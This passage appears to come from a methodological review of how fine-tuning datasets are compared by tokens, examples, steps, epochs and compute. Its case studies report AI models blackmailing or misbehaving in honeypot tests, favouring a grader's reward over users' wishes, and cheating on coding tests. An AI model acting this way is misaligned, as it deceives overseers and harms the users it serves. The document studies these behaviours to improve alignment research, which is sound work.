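The figure of 85 million is also uncertain, because the two datasets are hard to tell apart when their rates are this close to zero. The text reports only two sizes for the honeypot data with ethical reasoning, and the rate fell from 3% to 1% between them. If it fell steadily with each doubling of the data, it passed 2% at about 50 million tokens. The researchers treat 1% and 2% as within the margin of error when they compare versions of the advice data. By that standard, 50 million honeypot tokens might already have matched the advice, for a ratio of about 17. But less than 3 million tokens of advice might also have been enough, which would raise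 the ratio.

A developer who pays for generated text has another reason to be careful with the figure of 3 million tokens, which counts only the finished chats. For each chat, Claude drafted the user's question, reviewed and improved it, wrote a first answer, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that last step, training on the advice data left misalignment at 19%, hardly better than no training. The high efficiency therefore depends on this rewriting and is not a property of ethical advice in general. A fair comparison of costs would include the discarded drafts for both datasets.

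None of this casts doubt on the ranking, because more text can't explain the advice set's results. The advice set had fewer tokens than the honeypot sets and almost certainly fewer examples, and it would also have had fewer gradient steps unless the researchers trained on it for many more epochs. It still did as well as the largest honeypot set. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the 30-million-token and 85-million-token honeypot sets.

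### The check with exactly 8,000 transcripts

Kutasov and colleagues knew that the number of examples might matter. In the caption to the chart comparing the datasets, they report getting similar results when they repeated "a subset of these measurements" after filtering all datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts.

The caption doesn't identify the subset, so it is unclear whether the advice data was included. If the 3-million-token advice set had about 2,600 examples, the researchers couldn't have filtered it down to 8,000. To fit into 3 million tokens, 8,000 chats would have to average 375 tokens each, a third of the length of the published chat. The researchers may have had a larger pool of advice chats, or "all datasets" may have meant all the honeypot datasets in the subset.

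The check is useful even on the second reading. The honeypot datasets came from different instructions, and the researchers dropped every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved, so the datasets could easily have ended up with different numbers of examples. Responses with more ethical reasoning may also be longer. The main comparison held tokens nearly equal, and the repeat held transcripts equal. If the repeat included the responses with and without added reasoning, neither quantity is likely to explain the gap between 15% and 3%. The repeat would not show whether either quantity explains the factor of 28.

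### Coding transcripts with 158 million tokens per arm

A more systematic way to measure efficiency per token is to train on several amounts of each dataset. *WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. Most training tasks for these agents are built from a single pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a codebase, but the tasks in *WEAVE* combine several that depend on one another, so the agent has to make a series of connected changes.

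One study compared three datasets from the same code repositories: one with single pull requests, one that grouped pull requests merged within 30 days of each other, and the study's own dataset. The same model generated all the transcripts, the same filter removed bad ones, and each dataset had about 158 million tokens. After training on the study's dataset, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems. It solved 54.2% after training on single pull requests and 55.1% on the groups by date. SWE-bench Verified consists of single pull requests, so the test didn't favour the study's dataset.

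The budgets appear to count processed tokens, although Li and colleagues describe them as supervised tokens. Their dataset has 2,304 transcripts with a mean of 68,400 tokens, which gives the total of 158 million. Only the assistant's tokens are supervised. If the mean counted only those tokens, and they made up 22.5% of the text as in *TrajLong*'s coding transcripts, the average transcript would be about 300,000 tokens long. But no transcript exceeded the training window of 131,072 tokens. The comparison therefore appears to equalise processed tokens, and the number of supervised tokens may have differed between arms.

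The number of gradient steps probably differed too. Each batch held 16 transcripts, so three epochs of the *WEAVE* data took 432 steps. The researchers don't give the corresponding figures for the other two datasets. Tasks with one pull request need smaller changes, so their transcripts are probably shorter, and the same number of tokens would then include more transcripts and require more steps. An additional arm, which gives some idea of the possible difference, used 5,000 transcripts from an outside collection, SWE-rebench V2. At the same batch size and number of epochs, it would take about 940 steps. That model solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified, so more examples and updates evidently didn't make up for whatever the outside data lacked.

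(A second outside collection, daVinci-Agency, is harder to place. The main text of *WEAVE* says that the arm used the full collection, and the appendix says that the researchers sampled from it to reach the common budget.)

To see how the advantage changed with the amount of data, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model on four fractions of the budget, with three random seeds each. The scores below are percentages on their own benchmark. An unfinished task can earn partial credit, but no change can earn more credit than the changes it depends on.

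| Training data | 25% of budget | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pull requests | 9.2 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Grouped by date | 9.9 | 11.7 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| *WEAVE* | 12.6 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 17.8 |

A quarter of the *WEAVE* data did slightly better than all of the single pull requests. Li and colleagues conclude that their data is at least four times as efficient per token at that point. "At least" is appropriate because they didn't test any fraction smaller than a quarter.

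The ratio depends on the score being matched, though. Single pull requests gained about 1.6 points with each doubling of the data, and *WEAVE* gained about 2.6. If these trends continue outside the tested range, matching the 9.2 points from a quarter of the single pull requests would take about two fifths as much *WEAVE* data, a ratio of 2.5. Matching *WEAVE*'s 17.8 points would take about ten times the full budget of single pull requests. A single efficiency figure, such as 4 or 28, therefore holds only at one level of performance. The number of training steps also grew with the data in these runs, so the curves combine the effects of more text and more updates.

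### Synthetic documents matched on tokens and examples

It is possible to match tokens, examples and steps all at once if the examples have the same average length. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, arranged their data in this way. They wanted to know how far a model does what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its answers in reinforcement learning. They changed the model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos that a language model had written as if a certain claim were true. (Anthropic used documents of this general kind, including stories, in other parts of its work on Claude.)

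One copy of the model learned from the documents that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model gives the grader's preference more weight than the users'.

An imbalance in the documents could produce the same result. With twice as much text about the grader, the model might follow the grader's preference only because it had learned that preference better. Højmark and colleagues therefore matched token counts, so that both sides would contribute equally to the gradient, and document counts, so that neither would be more diverse. For the coding preferences, every set had exactly 4,600 documents and about 10.22 million tokens, and the token totals differed by less than 500. Each model trained on two sets for one epoch, in batches of 8 documents,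 which took 1,150 steps. The loss covered every token, so the number of supervised tokens equaled the number processed.

They could do this because they generated the documents themselves and could pick sets with the same average length, about 2,200 tokens. The method is less suitable for comparing chats with agentic transcripts, because selecting only transcripts as short as chats would discard the long tasks that the transcripts were collected to capture.

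Balancing the documents makes the behaviour of different models easier to interpret. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted the choice between two ways of building a list by 33 percentage points on average. For a version of the model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the shift was 86 points. Both models trained on the same documents, so the increase can't come from differences in the text. The researchers acknowledge that some documents may still be more believable than others. This could affect how strongly any one model appears to favour the grader.

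They also tested how much the result depends on which documents are sampled. Using an earlier version of the method and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, they trained five models on different random selections with the same number of tokens. At the end of training, the models used the preferred style 82% to 86% of the time. Each model gave only 200 to 245 usable answers, so chance in the test alone could produce a spread of that size, and the choice of documents seems to have mattered little. But any two selections shared more than 80% of their documents, and models trained on completely separate selections might have differed more.

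Changing the total number of tokens changed the models' behaviour, so the researchers kept it fixed. They don't report how large the effect was.

### Choosing tokens within examples

Token budgets can also apply inside each example. Wu and colleagues study methods that delete the less useful tokens from a prompt or exclude the less useful tokens of a response from the loss. All the methods train on the same examples in batches of 64, so only the tokens vary, while the number of situations and the number of steps per epoch stay the same.

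Their own method, BRIDGE, keeps 75% of the prompt tokens and 75% of the supervised response tokens. Some rival methods work on only one side. To compare them, the researchers kept the untouched side whole and adjusted the other until the total was as close as possible to

$$0.75\,|P| + 0.75\,|R|$$

where |P| and |R| are the lengths of the prompt and the response. This sum treats a prompt token and a response token as interchangeable, although only the response token carries loss. Deleting a quarter of the prompt tokens reduced the text for Llama-3.2-3B from 8.55 to 7.89 million tokens, so the dataset has about 2.6 million prompt tokens and 5.9 million response tokens. The formula then gives roughly the following budgets.

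| Selection | Prompt tokens kept | Supervised response tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 million | 5.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Both sides | 2.0 million | 4.4 million | 6.4 million |
| Response only | 2.6 million | 3.8 million | 6.4 million |
| Prompt only | 0.5 million | 5.9 million | 6.4 million |

The last three rows have the same total, but the prompt-only method trains on over 50% more supervised tokens than the response-only methods and has to delete about four fifths of the prompt. When a response is more than three times as long as its prompt, even deleting the whole prompt wouldn't meet the budget.

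BRIDGE scored 15.96% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 14.67% for the best response-only method. It also had roughly 15% more supervised tokens, so the lead may not come entirely from better selection. A more controlled comparison kept the token scores and the budgets for prompt and response tokens the same, and varied only whether the two selections took account of each other. This coordination added 0.92 points, or 1.66 when the methods kept only half of the prompt tokens and half of the response tokens. These were single runs, and BRIDGE's score on MATH varied by about half a point between seeds, so the 0.92-point gain is not much larger than the noise.

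The budgets also applied to only one pass through the data. On Llama, all the methods ran for three epochs. On Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers tuned the number of epochs for each method, so BRIDGE ran for three, random selection for two and one rival for one. That is reasonable for finding each method's best result, but it made the total number of training tokens far from equal.

A random selection with the same budget turned out to be an important control. Fine-tuning on maths often damages other abilities, and training Llama on all the tokens lowered its average on four general tests from 45.5% to 40.8%. The average was 46.7% with BRIDGE and 45.3% with a random 75% of the tokens, so most of the protection came from dropping tokens, whichever ones they were. The random selection did much worse on MATH, however, at 11.3%. The pattern was different on Gemma-3-4B, where the random selection averaged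 45.8%, close to the 44.5% for all tokens, and BRIDGE averaged 52.1%.

### What an equal-token result supports

If two datasets have the same number of supervised tokens and one produces a better model, its text was more useful per token, at that number of tokens and with those training settings. A developer with room for a fixed amount of additional text in a training mixture needs to know this, and can act on it without knowing why that dataset did better.

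The result of a token-matched comparison may not hold at other token budgets. A dataset with a few hundred very good long transcripts could lead at 1 million tokens but fall behind at 50 million, once the model has little left to learn from those situations and the other dataset keeps adding new ones. The result also doesn't show which dataset is better per example, which matters more when experts write the data.

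Explaining why one dataset works better than another requires additional runs. In the Anthropic comparison, the two most helpful runs would both train on honeypot responses that reason about ethics. One would use about 1,000 transcripts, to match the 3 million tokens of advice. The other would use about 2,600 transcripts (nearly 8 million tokens), to match the estimated number of advice chats. If the larger set did as well as the advice and the smaller one did much worse, the apparent efficiency of advice would mostly reflect its shorter examples. If both did much worse, there would be good reason to think that the model learns something from advising users that it doesn't learn from resisting temptation in honeypots.

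## Matching gradient steps, epochs and compute

Instead of examples or tokens, a researcher can match the number of gradient steps, the number of epochs or the compute that training takes.

Two arms match on gradient steps when the model receives the same number of updates in each. The number of updates limits how far training can move the weights. With Adam, the type of optimiser most common in fine-tuning, the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on how much text the batch holds. Arms match on epochs when the model goes through each dataset the same number of times. They match on compute when training takes the same number of arithmetic operations, C, which researchers commonly estimate as

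$$C \approx 6\,N\,T$$

where N is the number of weights in the model and T the number of processed tokens, counting repeats. (The estimate leaves out some of the work of relating distant tokens to each other, so it is too low for very long transcripts.)

The table applies each match to dataset A (8,000 chats) and dataset B (800 transcripts), with 80 examples per batch. It assumes that B has the same supervised share as *TrajLong*'s coding transcripts.

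| Match | Dataset | Epochs | Steps | Supervised tokens seen | Processed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | A | 1 | 100 | 3.2 million | 4 million |
| Epochs | B | 1 | 10 | 3.2 million | 14 million |
| Steps | A | 1 | 100 | 3.2 million | 4 million |
| Steps | B | 10 | 100 | 32 million | 140 million |
| Compute | A | 3.5 | 350 | 11 million | 14 million |
| Compute | B | 1 | 10 | 3.2 million | 14 million |

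Training for the same number of steps uses the same amount of data only if each batch holds the same amount. Here, batches from A and B hold different amounts, so after 100 steps the model has trained on ten times as many supervised tokens from B as from A.

When models train for the same number of epochs, those with more examples get more updates. This complicates a result from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), whose *Tülu 3* describes in detail how they trained a family of open models. They trained on subsamples of their SFT mixture and found that the average score kept improving as they included more data. If every run lasted their usual two epochs, a model trained on half of the mixture also got half as many updates. The result can still help a developer decide whether to train on everything, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from new examples and how much from longer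 training.

### Many passes through a few examples

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared training sets of different sizes at a fixed number of updates. They took random subsets of 200 to 51,200 examples from Dolci, a dataset made for the open model Olmo 3. Every example contained a long reasoning trace, and none exceeded 10,000 tokens. They used a batch size of one, so the number of updates equals the number of examples times the number of epochs. A budget of 51,200 updates therefore allows one pass through 51,200 examples or 32 passes through 1,600.

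Because the subsets came from the same pool, arms with the same budget also processed about the same number of tokens and used about the same compute. They differed only in how many distinct examples the model saw and how often. Each arm started from the base model with its own learning-rate schedule. A checkpoint saved halfway through a longer run would have been at a disadvantage because the learning rate would still have been high.

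The researchers tested the models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows average accuracy across the three tests. The figures in brackets are for memorisation, measured as the share of tokens in a sample of the training data that the model predicted correctly.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
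| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (76%) | 15.0% (77%) | 8.4% (77%) |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% (79%) | 18.9% (79%) | 16.2% (82%) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% (84%) | 25.4% (84%) | 21.8% (89%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92%) | 33.4% (92%) | 29.1% (96%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98%) | 37.6% (98%) | 25.7% (100%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% (100%) | 34.4% (100%) | 18.7% (100%) |
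| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 passes through 1,600 examples and 17% after one pass through 51,200. In all three models, even 400 examples repeated 128 times gave better results than 51,200 examples seen once.

The gains stopped at about the time a model had memorised its training data. Olmo3-7B's accuracy then stayed level, while Qwen3-4B's peaked at 8 epochs and fell by more than half by 128. The number of distinct examples fell from 6,400 to 400 over the same range, so Qwen3-4B's decline may come from too much repetition, too little variety, or both.

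Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by a search on the one-epoch run and then used it for every other arm. This favours the one-epoch arm, which still did worst, so the choice of learning rate doesn't explain the main result. The results in the lower rows are less certain, because a learning rate that suits one epoch may be too high for 128, and Qwen3-4B had the highest rate of the three models.

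A second experiment trained Olmo3-7B on maths solutions generated by Qwen3-8B. The model averaged 26.1% after 16 passes through 400 examples (6,400 updates), but only 13.3% after one pass through 25,600 examples, which took four times as many updates. More distinct examples still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same, since 16 passes through 1,600 examples gave 35.5%. Comparing 400 examples with 25,600 at one epoch each would have greatly underestimated what the smaller set could do.

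### Answers that never finish

The one-epoch models finished an answer within the 30,000-token limit in only 24% of attempts, compared with 89% for models trained for 32 epochs. An unfinished attempt has no final answer and counts as wrong. For Olmo3-7B on GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues also report accuracy among finished answers alone.

| Epochs | Examples | Answers finished | Correct, all attempts | Correct, finished answers |
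|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, so on this test repetition mainly taught the model to finish its reasoning. It may also have improved the reasoning. The one-epoch model finished only about a third of the questions, and those were probably easier than average, so 41% accuracy on nearly all the questions could reflect more skill than 43% on that third.

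Training on wrong solutions also worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 when every training solution had a wrong final answer, and 37.3% when every one was correct. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions may have come from harder, more instructive problems. The result also fits the idea that the model was learning the form of a long solution, including how to end it, more than the mathematics.

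The difference between 17% and 39% is therefore real, but it doesn't measure how much a model learns from repeated data in general. A dataset of short replies may show no such effect, because a model trained on short replies rarely has trouble stopping.

### Three schedules of 640 steps

Ren and colleagues ran a similar test with larger batches in their work on maths solutions with reasoning traces. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on three schedules, each with 640 gradient steps. The last row of the table shows a separate run of one epoch at the original batch size.

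| Distinct examples | Batch size | Epochs | Steps | Examples processed | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 640 | 163,840 | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| 2,560 | 32 | 8 | 640 | 20,480 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 640 | 20,480 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 20,480 | 256 | 1 | 80 | 20,480 | 44.3% | 44.6% |

The second and third rows match on steps, batch size and examples processed. Eight passes through an eighth of the data beat one pass through all of it by about 13 points on both tests. This agrees with Kopiczko and colleagues' result, although the models, data and batch sizes differed.

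Ren and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that more varied data helps when epochs and steps are equal. But the first schedule used batches eight times as large as the other two, so it processed eight times as many examples and used about eight times as much compute. The gain of 4.3 points on AIME24 could come from the variety, from the less noisy updates that larger batches provide, or from both. To isolate variety, a researcher could train on the 2,560 examples in batches of 256 for 640 steps, though this would take 64 epochs, and that much repetition might itself harm the model.

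The last two rows help to explain why repetition works. Both arms made one pass through the same 20,480 examples, but one divided them into 640 updates and the other into 80. Eight times as many updates raised the score by only 2 to 4 points, which is not much more than the variation Ren and colleagues found between random seeds. Seeing each example several times mattered far more than updating the weights more often. (The runs appear to have shared one learning rate, and a rate chosen for batches of 256 may not be the best for batches of 32.)

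Matching steps is not enough when one of the datasets being compared is much smaller. If a researcher trains on each dataset for 640 steps at the same batch size, the model repeats the smaller one more often. With long reasoning traces, that repetition can help more than the larger dataset's extra variety.

### Scores that fall before they rise

The full eight-epoch run also shows how much a result can depend on when the researcher stops training. Ren and colleagues repeated the run with three random seeds and tested the model at intervals, using benchmarks that included LiveCodeBench for programming and IFEval for instruction following.

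| Steps | Epochs | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | ¼ | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 40 | ½ | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 1 | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 2 | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 4 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 8 | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

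All three scores drop sharply in the first quarter of an epoch and then climb past their starting values. Ren and colleagues call this dip-and-recovery and explain it by the order in which the model learns. The model first copies the most obvious feature of the training data, its length, and produces very long responses that repeat the same unproductive ideas. Later it learns to check its work, drop a failing approach and stop. The response lengths in the last column support this account.

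Earlier researchers, including Huan and colleagues in 2025, concluded that SFT on maths improves maths but generalises poorly to other tasks. Ren and colleagues reproduced that finding by training for one epoch. Their model's AIME24 score rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, while its GPQA score rose by less than 3 points and its IFEval score fell by 10 points. With further training, the scores on the other tasks recovered and ended above the base model's, so the one-epoch test was run before the recovery was complete.

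A lower learning rate prolongs the dip. At a fifth of the usual rate, the model scored 41.6% on IFEval after two epochs, but at the usual rate it had reached 61.7% by then. Two arms with equal steps can therefore be at very different stages of learning.

The dip can reverse the ranking of two datasets. Ren and colleagues' model trained without the traces had no dip of this size, because its training data contained nothing as long to imitate. At step 40 it led on GPQA, by 44.4% to about 40%, but by step 640 the model trained with traces led by 63.3% to 48.3%. Both comparisons match exactly on examples, epochs and steps, yet they favour different datasets. Testing at several points during training would reveal this problem, which a single test at the end of a short run would miss.

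But longer training is not always better. Small models may never recover, as with Qwen3-1.7B, which ended below its starting scores on GPQA and IFEval. Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model for 16 epochs at a constant learning rate, twice the original. Its AIME24 score peaked at 56.7% after four epochs and fell to 37.0% by the end. With the original rate and a gradual decay, 16 epochs did no visible harm.

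### Why two epochs were enough for Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about repetition. While preparing Tülu 3, they fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on the Tülu 2 mixture for varying numbers of epochs. Two epochs gave the best average score, which surprised them because they had expected longer training to help. Similarly, O'Neill and colleagues found that models began to overfit after about two epochs.

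One difference is what the experiments held fixed. Lambert and colleagues kept the dataset the same and let the number of updates grow with the epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed in their main comparison, so more epochs meant fewer examples. But this difference can't explain the disagreement, because some of Kopiczko and colleagues' arms can also be compared at a fixed dataset size. Training on the same 3,200 maths examples for eight epochs instead of two raised accuracy from 17.3% to 33.3%.

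The kind of data is a better explanation. Tülu 2 is a general mixture of instructions and answers, while the other experiments used long reasoning traces. Ren and colleagues compared maths data with and without traces, using the same problems and training schedule. Without traces, the model had nearly finished improving after two epochs. Its GPQA score was 49.2% then and 48.3% after eight, and its LiveCodeBench score was 40.3% both times. With traces, GPQA rose from 51.7% to 63.4% between the second epoch and the eighth, and LiveCodeBench rose from 48.2% to 54.5%. The traces therefore account for the difference in how long the model kept improving.

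The tests differ as well. AIME and GPQA give no credit for an unfinished answer, which penalises early checkpoints heavily. Lambert and colleagues averaged over a broad set of benchmarks, where a gain in one skill can cancel a loss in another. Their base model was also older, and its pretraining may have prepared it less well for long reasoning.

A general mixture can support more than two epochs in other circumstances. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model for 12 epochs on an instruction dataset of 25 billion tokens, and its scores on two maths tests and a knowledge test generally kept rising. A diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. Training hides a different random selection of tokens on each pass, so a repeated example is a partly new task. The result may not apply to models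 that predict the next token.

Research on pretraining suggests that the effect of model size on the best number of repetitions depends on what is held fixed. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, repeated a small amount of high-quality text up to seven times within a larger body of web text. When they gave models of every size the same total number of training tokens, the best number of repetitions fell as models grew. When they increased the total in proportion to model size, the best number rose slightly. The type of text mattered more than either change. Mathematics did best with about five repetitions, and code, medicine and Wikipedia did best with fewer.

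SFT usually resembles the first case, since researchers train small and large models on the same dataset. Yet Kopiczko and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B peaked at fewer epochs than Qwen3-8B, the opposite of the pretraining trend. One study measured validation loss and the other accuracy, and the two can diverge, as when Olmo3-7B's validation loss rose substantially with repetition while its accuracy improved. The best number of epochs for one model size or training stage may not suit another, so researchers have to test it.

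### Counting the cost of choosing data

For most pairs of datasets, matching compute means matching the number of tokens processed. When a researcher uses a model to select the data, the compute used for selection also counts.

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), by Yin and Rush, includes this cost in the budget. Its authors argue that compute limits the fine-tuning of language models more often than a shortage of data does. They define the best subset S of a dataset D as

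$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \subseteq D} P(V; T(S)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{T(S)} + \sum_{x \in D} C_{v(x)} \le K$$

T(S) is the model trained on S, and P(V; T(S)) is its performance on a validation set V. The first term is the compute used to train on the subset. The second is the compute used to calculate a usefulness score v(x) for every example x in the whole dataset, since the method has to score an example before it can reject it. Their sum may not exceed the budget K.

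Suppose a researcher scores 100,000 equally long examples with the model that will later be fine-tuned, then keeps the best 10,000. Scoring an example takes one forward pass, which uses about a third as much compute as training on it. Scoring all 100,000 therefore uses as much compute as training on about 33,000 examples, over three times what training on the selected 10,000 uses. A fair baseline would be a model trained on about 43,000 random examples, or on 10,000 random examples for a little over four epochs.

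| Way of scoring 100,000 examples | Cost of scoring | Random examples affordable for the same total |
|---|---|---|
| By length | almost nothing | 10,000 |
| Forward pass, model a tenth of the size | 3,300 | 13,300 |
| Forward pass, same model | 33,000 | 43,000 |
| Gradient for each example, same model | 100,000 | 110,000 |

The table measures compute in units of training on one example. In the last row, the compute-matched baseline could train on the entire dataset and have compute left over. A selection method might easily outperform training on 10,000 random examples and still do worse than this baseline.

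Whether to count the compute used for data selection in the budget depends on how often the researcher will reuse the selection. If a laboratory scores a dataset once and trains 20 models on the result, each model's share is a twentieth of the scoring compute. A researcher who only wants to know which examples are better, not which procedure uses less compute, can leave selection out of the budget, but should then not claim that the method saves compute.

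The size of the budget can also change which data is best. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (Wan, Zhang and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a small neural network that learns a curve made by adding a wave to a straight line. The network was trained on one of two datasets, each with 50,000 points. One contained only points where the wave is zero, so almost all of them lay on the line. The other sampled the whole curve. The simpler dataset gave the lower validation loss with little training, but the complete one did with more training.

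This toy problem doesn't establish that language models behave the same way, but it does show that a ranking at one budget needn't hold at another. Ren and colleagues' results with and without traces confirm this for a real model. Wan and colleagues also developed a method that chooses data for a given budget, but their budget counts only the passes that train the final model. By Yin and Rush's standard, it should also include the compute used to choose the data. A survey of efficient training, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), discusses the two approaches together and concludes that the best selection strategy depends on both the value of the data and the compute needed to find it.

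### Repeating small alignment datasets

Alignment datasets are often so small that matching on epochs would make a comparison unfair. With 128 examples per batch, one epoch takes 8 updates for 1,000 examples and 79 for 10,000. If the larger dataset produces a more honest model after one epoch, the smaller one may have provided too few updates to show an effect. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by training on their 1,000-example sets for 15 epochs.

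Matching on steps solves that problem but gives the smaller dataset ten times as many repetitions. For long reasoning traces, the evidence suggests the extra repetition would help considerably. For short replies, such as ordinary refusals, the results from Tülu 3 and from the maths data without traces suggest the benefit would stop after a few passes. Agentic transcripts are long and often contain reasoning, so repetition may affect them more as it does the traces, but neither Kopiczko and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues trained on them.

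For the most informative comparison, researchers would train on each dataset for several numbers of epochs, perhaps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and report every result. If one dataset leads throughout, the choice of what to match doesn't matter. If the ranking changes, the researchers can report where, and a developer can look up the result for the amount of training they plan to do. Each run needs its own learning-rate schedule, for the same reason that Kopiczko and colleagues trained every arm from the start.

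These studies provide little direct evidence about safety. Kopiczko and colleagues measured reasoning and general knowledge, and found that Olmo3-7B forgot less general knowledge when it was trained repeatedly on 200 examples than when it made one pass through a larger set with the same number of updates. This is mild evidence against the worry that repetition erases earlier training. But they started from a base model without safety training, so the result is little evidence of whether repetition would weaken refusals that a model had already learned.

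Ren and colleagues compared their three schedules on two tests related to honesty, and repetition was an advantage on only one. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, 96.2% of answers were helpful after eight passes through the small set and 86.3% after one pass through the large one. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented information, the single pass did slightly better, scoring 75.2% against 72.6%.

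The eight-epoch run that restored instruction following also left the model much more willing to comply with harmful requests than it was at the start. Researchers who see other scores dip and recover should not expect refusals to recover as well.

Unfinished answers could also distort a safety test, but in the opposite direction from a maths test. A model that reaches the token limit while still reasoning gives no final answer, harmful or otherwise. If the judge reads only final answers and counts missing ones as safe, a model at the bottom of its dip will look safer than it is. Reporting the share of finished answers alongside the rate of harmful answers would reveal this.

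A direct test of repetition on alignment data would not need much compute. A researcher could take 3,200 advice chats like those of Kutasov and colleagues, train one model on all of them once, and train another on a random 400 of them eight times. Both runs would use the same batch size and number of updates, and nearly the same number of tokens and amount of compute. The researcher could then use honeypots to test which model misbehaves less, and harmless requests to test whether the second model had merely memorised a cautious tone and applied it everywhere.

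## Control runs, learning rates and random variation

Many alignment experiments test whether a new dataset helps at all. The researcher trains one model with the dataset and a control model without it. The result depends partly on what the control model gets instead.

### Adding a dataset or substituting it

A researcher can add the new dataset to an existing mixture, which makes training longer, or replace part of the mixture with it, which removes other data. Either way, the new dataset is not the only difference between the model trained on the new mixture and the model trained on the original one.

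Suppose a developer has 10 million supervised tokens of ordinary chat and 1 million of new safety data, and fills each batch with 20,000 supervised tokens. The last column of the table gives invented figures for the share of harmful requests that each model helps with.

| Arm | Ordinary chat | Safety set | Filler | Steps | Harmful requests helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 10 million | – | – | 500 | 20% |
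| Safety set added | 10 million | 1 million | – | 550 | 8% |
| Filler added | 10 million | – | 1 million | 550 | 17% |
| Safety set substituted | 9 million | 1 million | – | 500 | 10% |

Adding the safety set lowers the rate by 12 points, but it also gives the model 50 more updates. Adding filler instead, meaning text unrelated to the behaviour under test, lowers the rate by 3 points, so only 9 of the 12 points come from the content of the safety set.

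Substituting the safety set lowers the rate by 10 points without changing the number of steps, but the result depends on which million tokens the developer removed. Removing a random tenth of the chats would have little effect, but removing older refusals would hide part of the benefit of the new data. In that case, the right control would be a model trained on the remaining 9 million tokens and 1 million tokens of filler.

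A developer needs the filler arm only to find out why the rate fell. To decide whether to include the safety set, they can skip that arm and count the full 12-point drop, since the longer training comes with the set.

No filler is completely neutral. Maths solutions with reasoning traces made Ren and colleagues' models comply with more harmful requests, so almost any safety set would look good compared with that filler. Using more of the ordinary mixture as filler is usually safer.

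### Anthropic's documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues tested synthetic documents as well as the advice chats that matched a far larger honeypot set. They trained a base model, which has had only pretraining, on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about an AI that acts in line with Anthropic's constitution. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on generic chat transcripts. A baseline model trained on the same kind of transcripts, but not the stories, misbehaved significantly more often in the honeypots.

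This comparison corresponds to the first two rows of the table above. It shows that adding the story stage to this training process helps. It can't show that the well-behaved AI characters were the reason, because the model also had 14 million more tokens of training, all of it fiction. The researchers think that models learn from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly, and that the stories changed this expectation. They could test this explanation by training another model on equally long stories with no AI in them, written by the same generator. If that model improved as much, the explanation would be wrong.

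In a larger experiment, a mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the document set grew, up to 350 million tokens. This trend is stronger evidence than a single comparison, because merely having a document stage would not produce a steady decline. But the larger sets also involved more training.

The smaller document sets were not random subsets of the larger ones, either. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly confounds their comparison of models trained on different amounts, though they don't expect a noticeable effect. They had found some types of document more effective than others, so if the larger sets contained more of the effective types, the decline would partly reflect better documents. Random subsets of the largest set would have avoided the problem.

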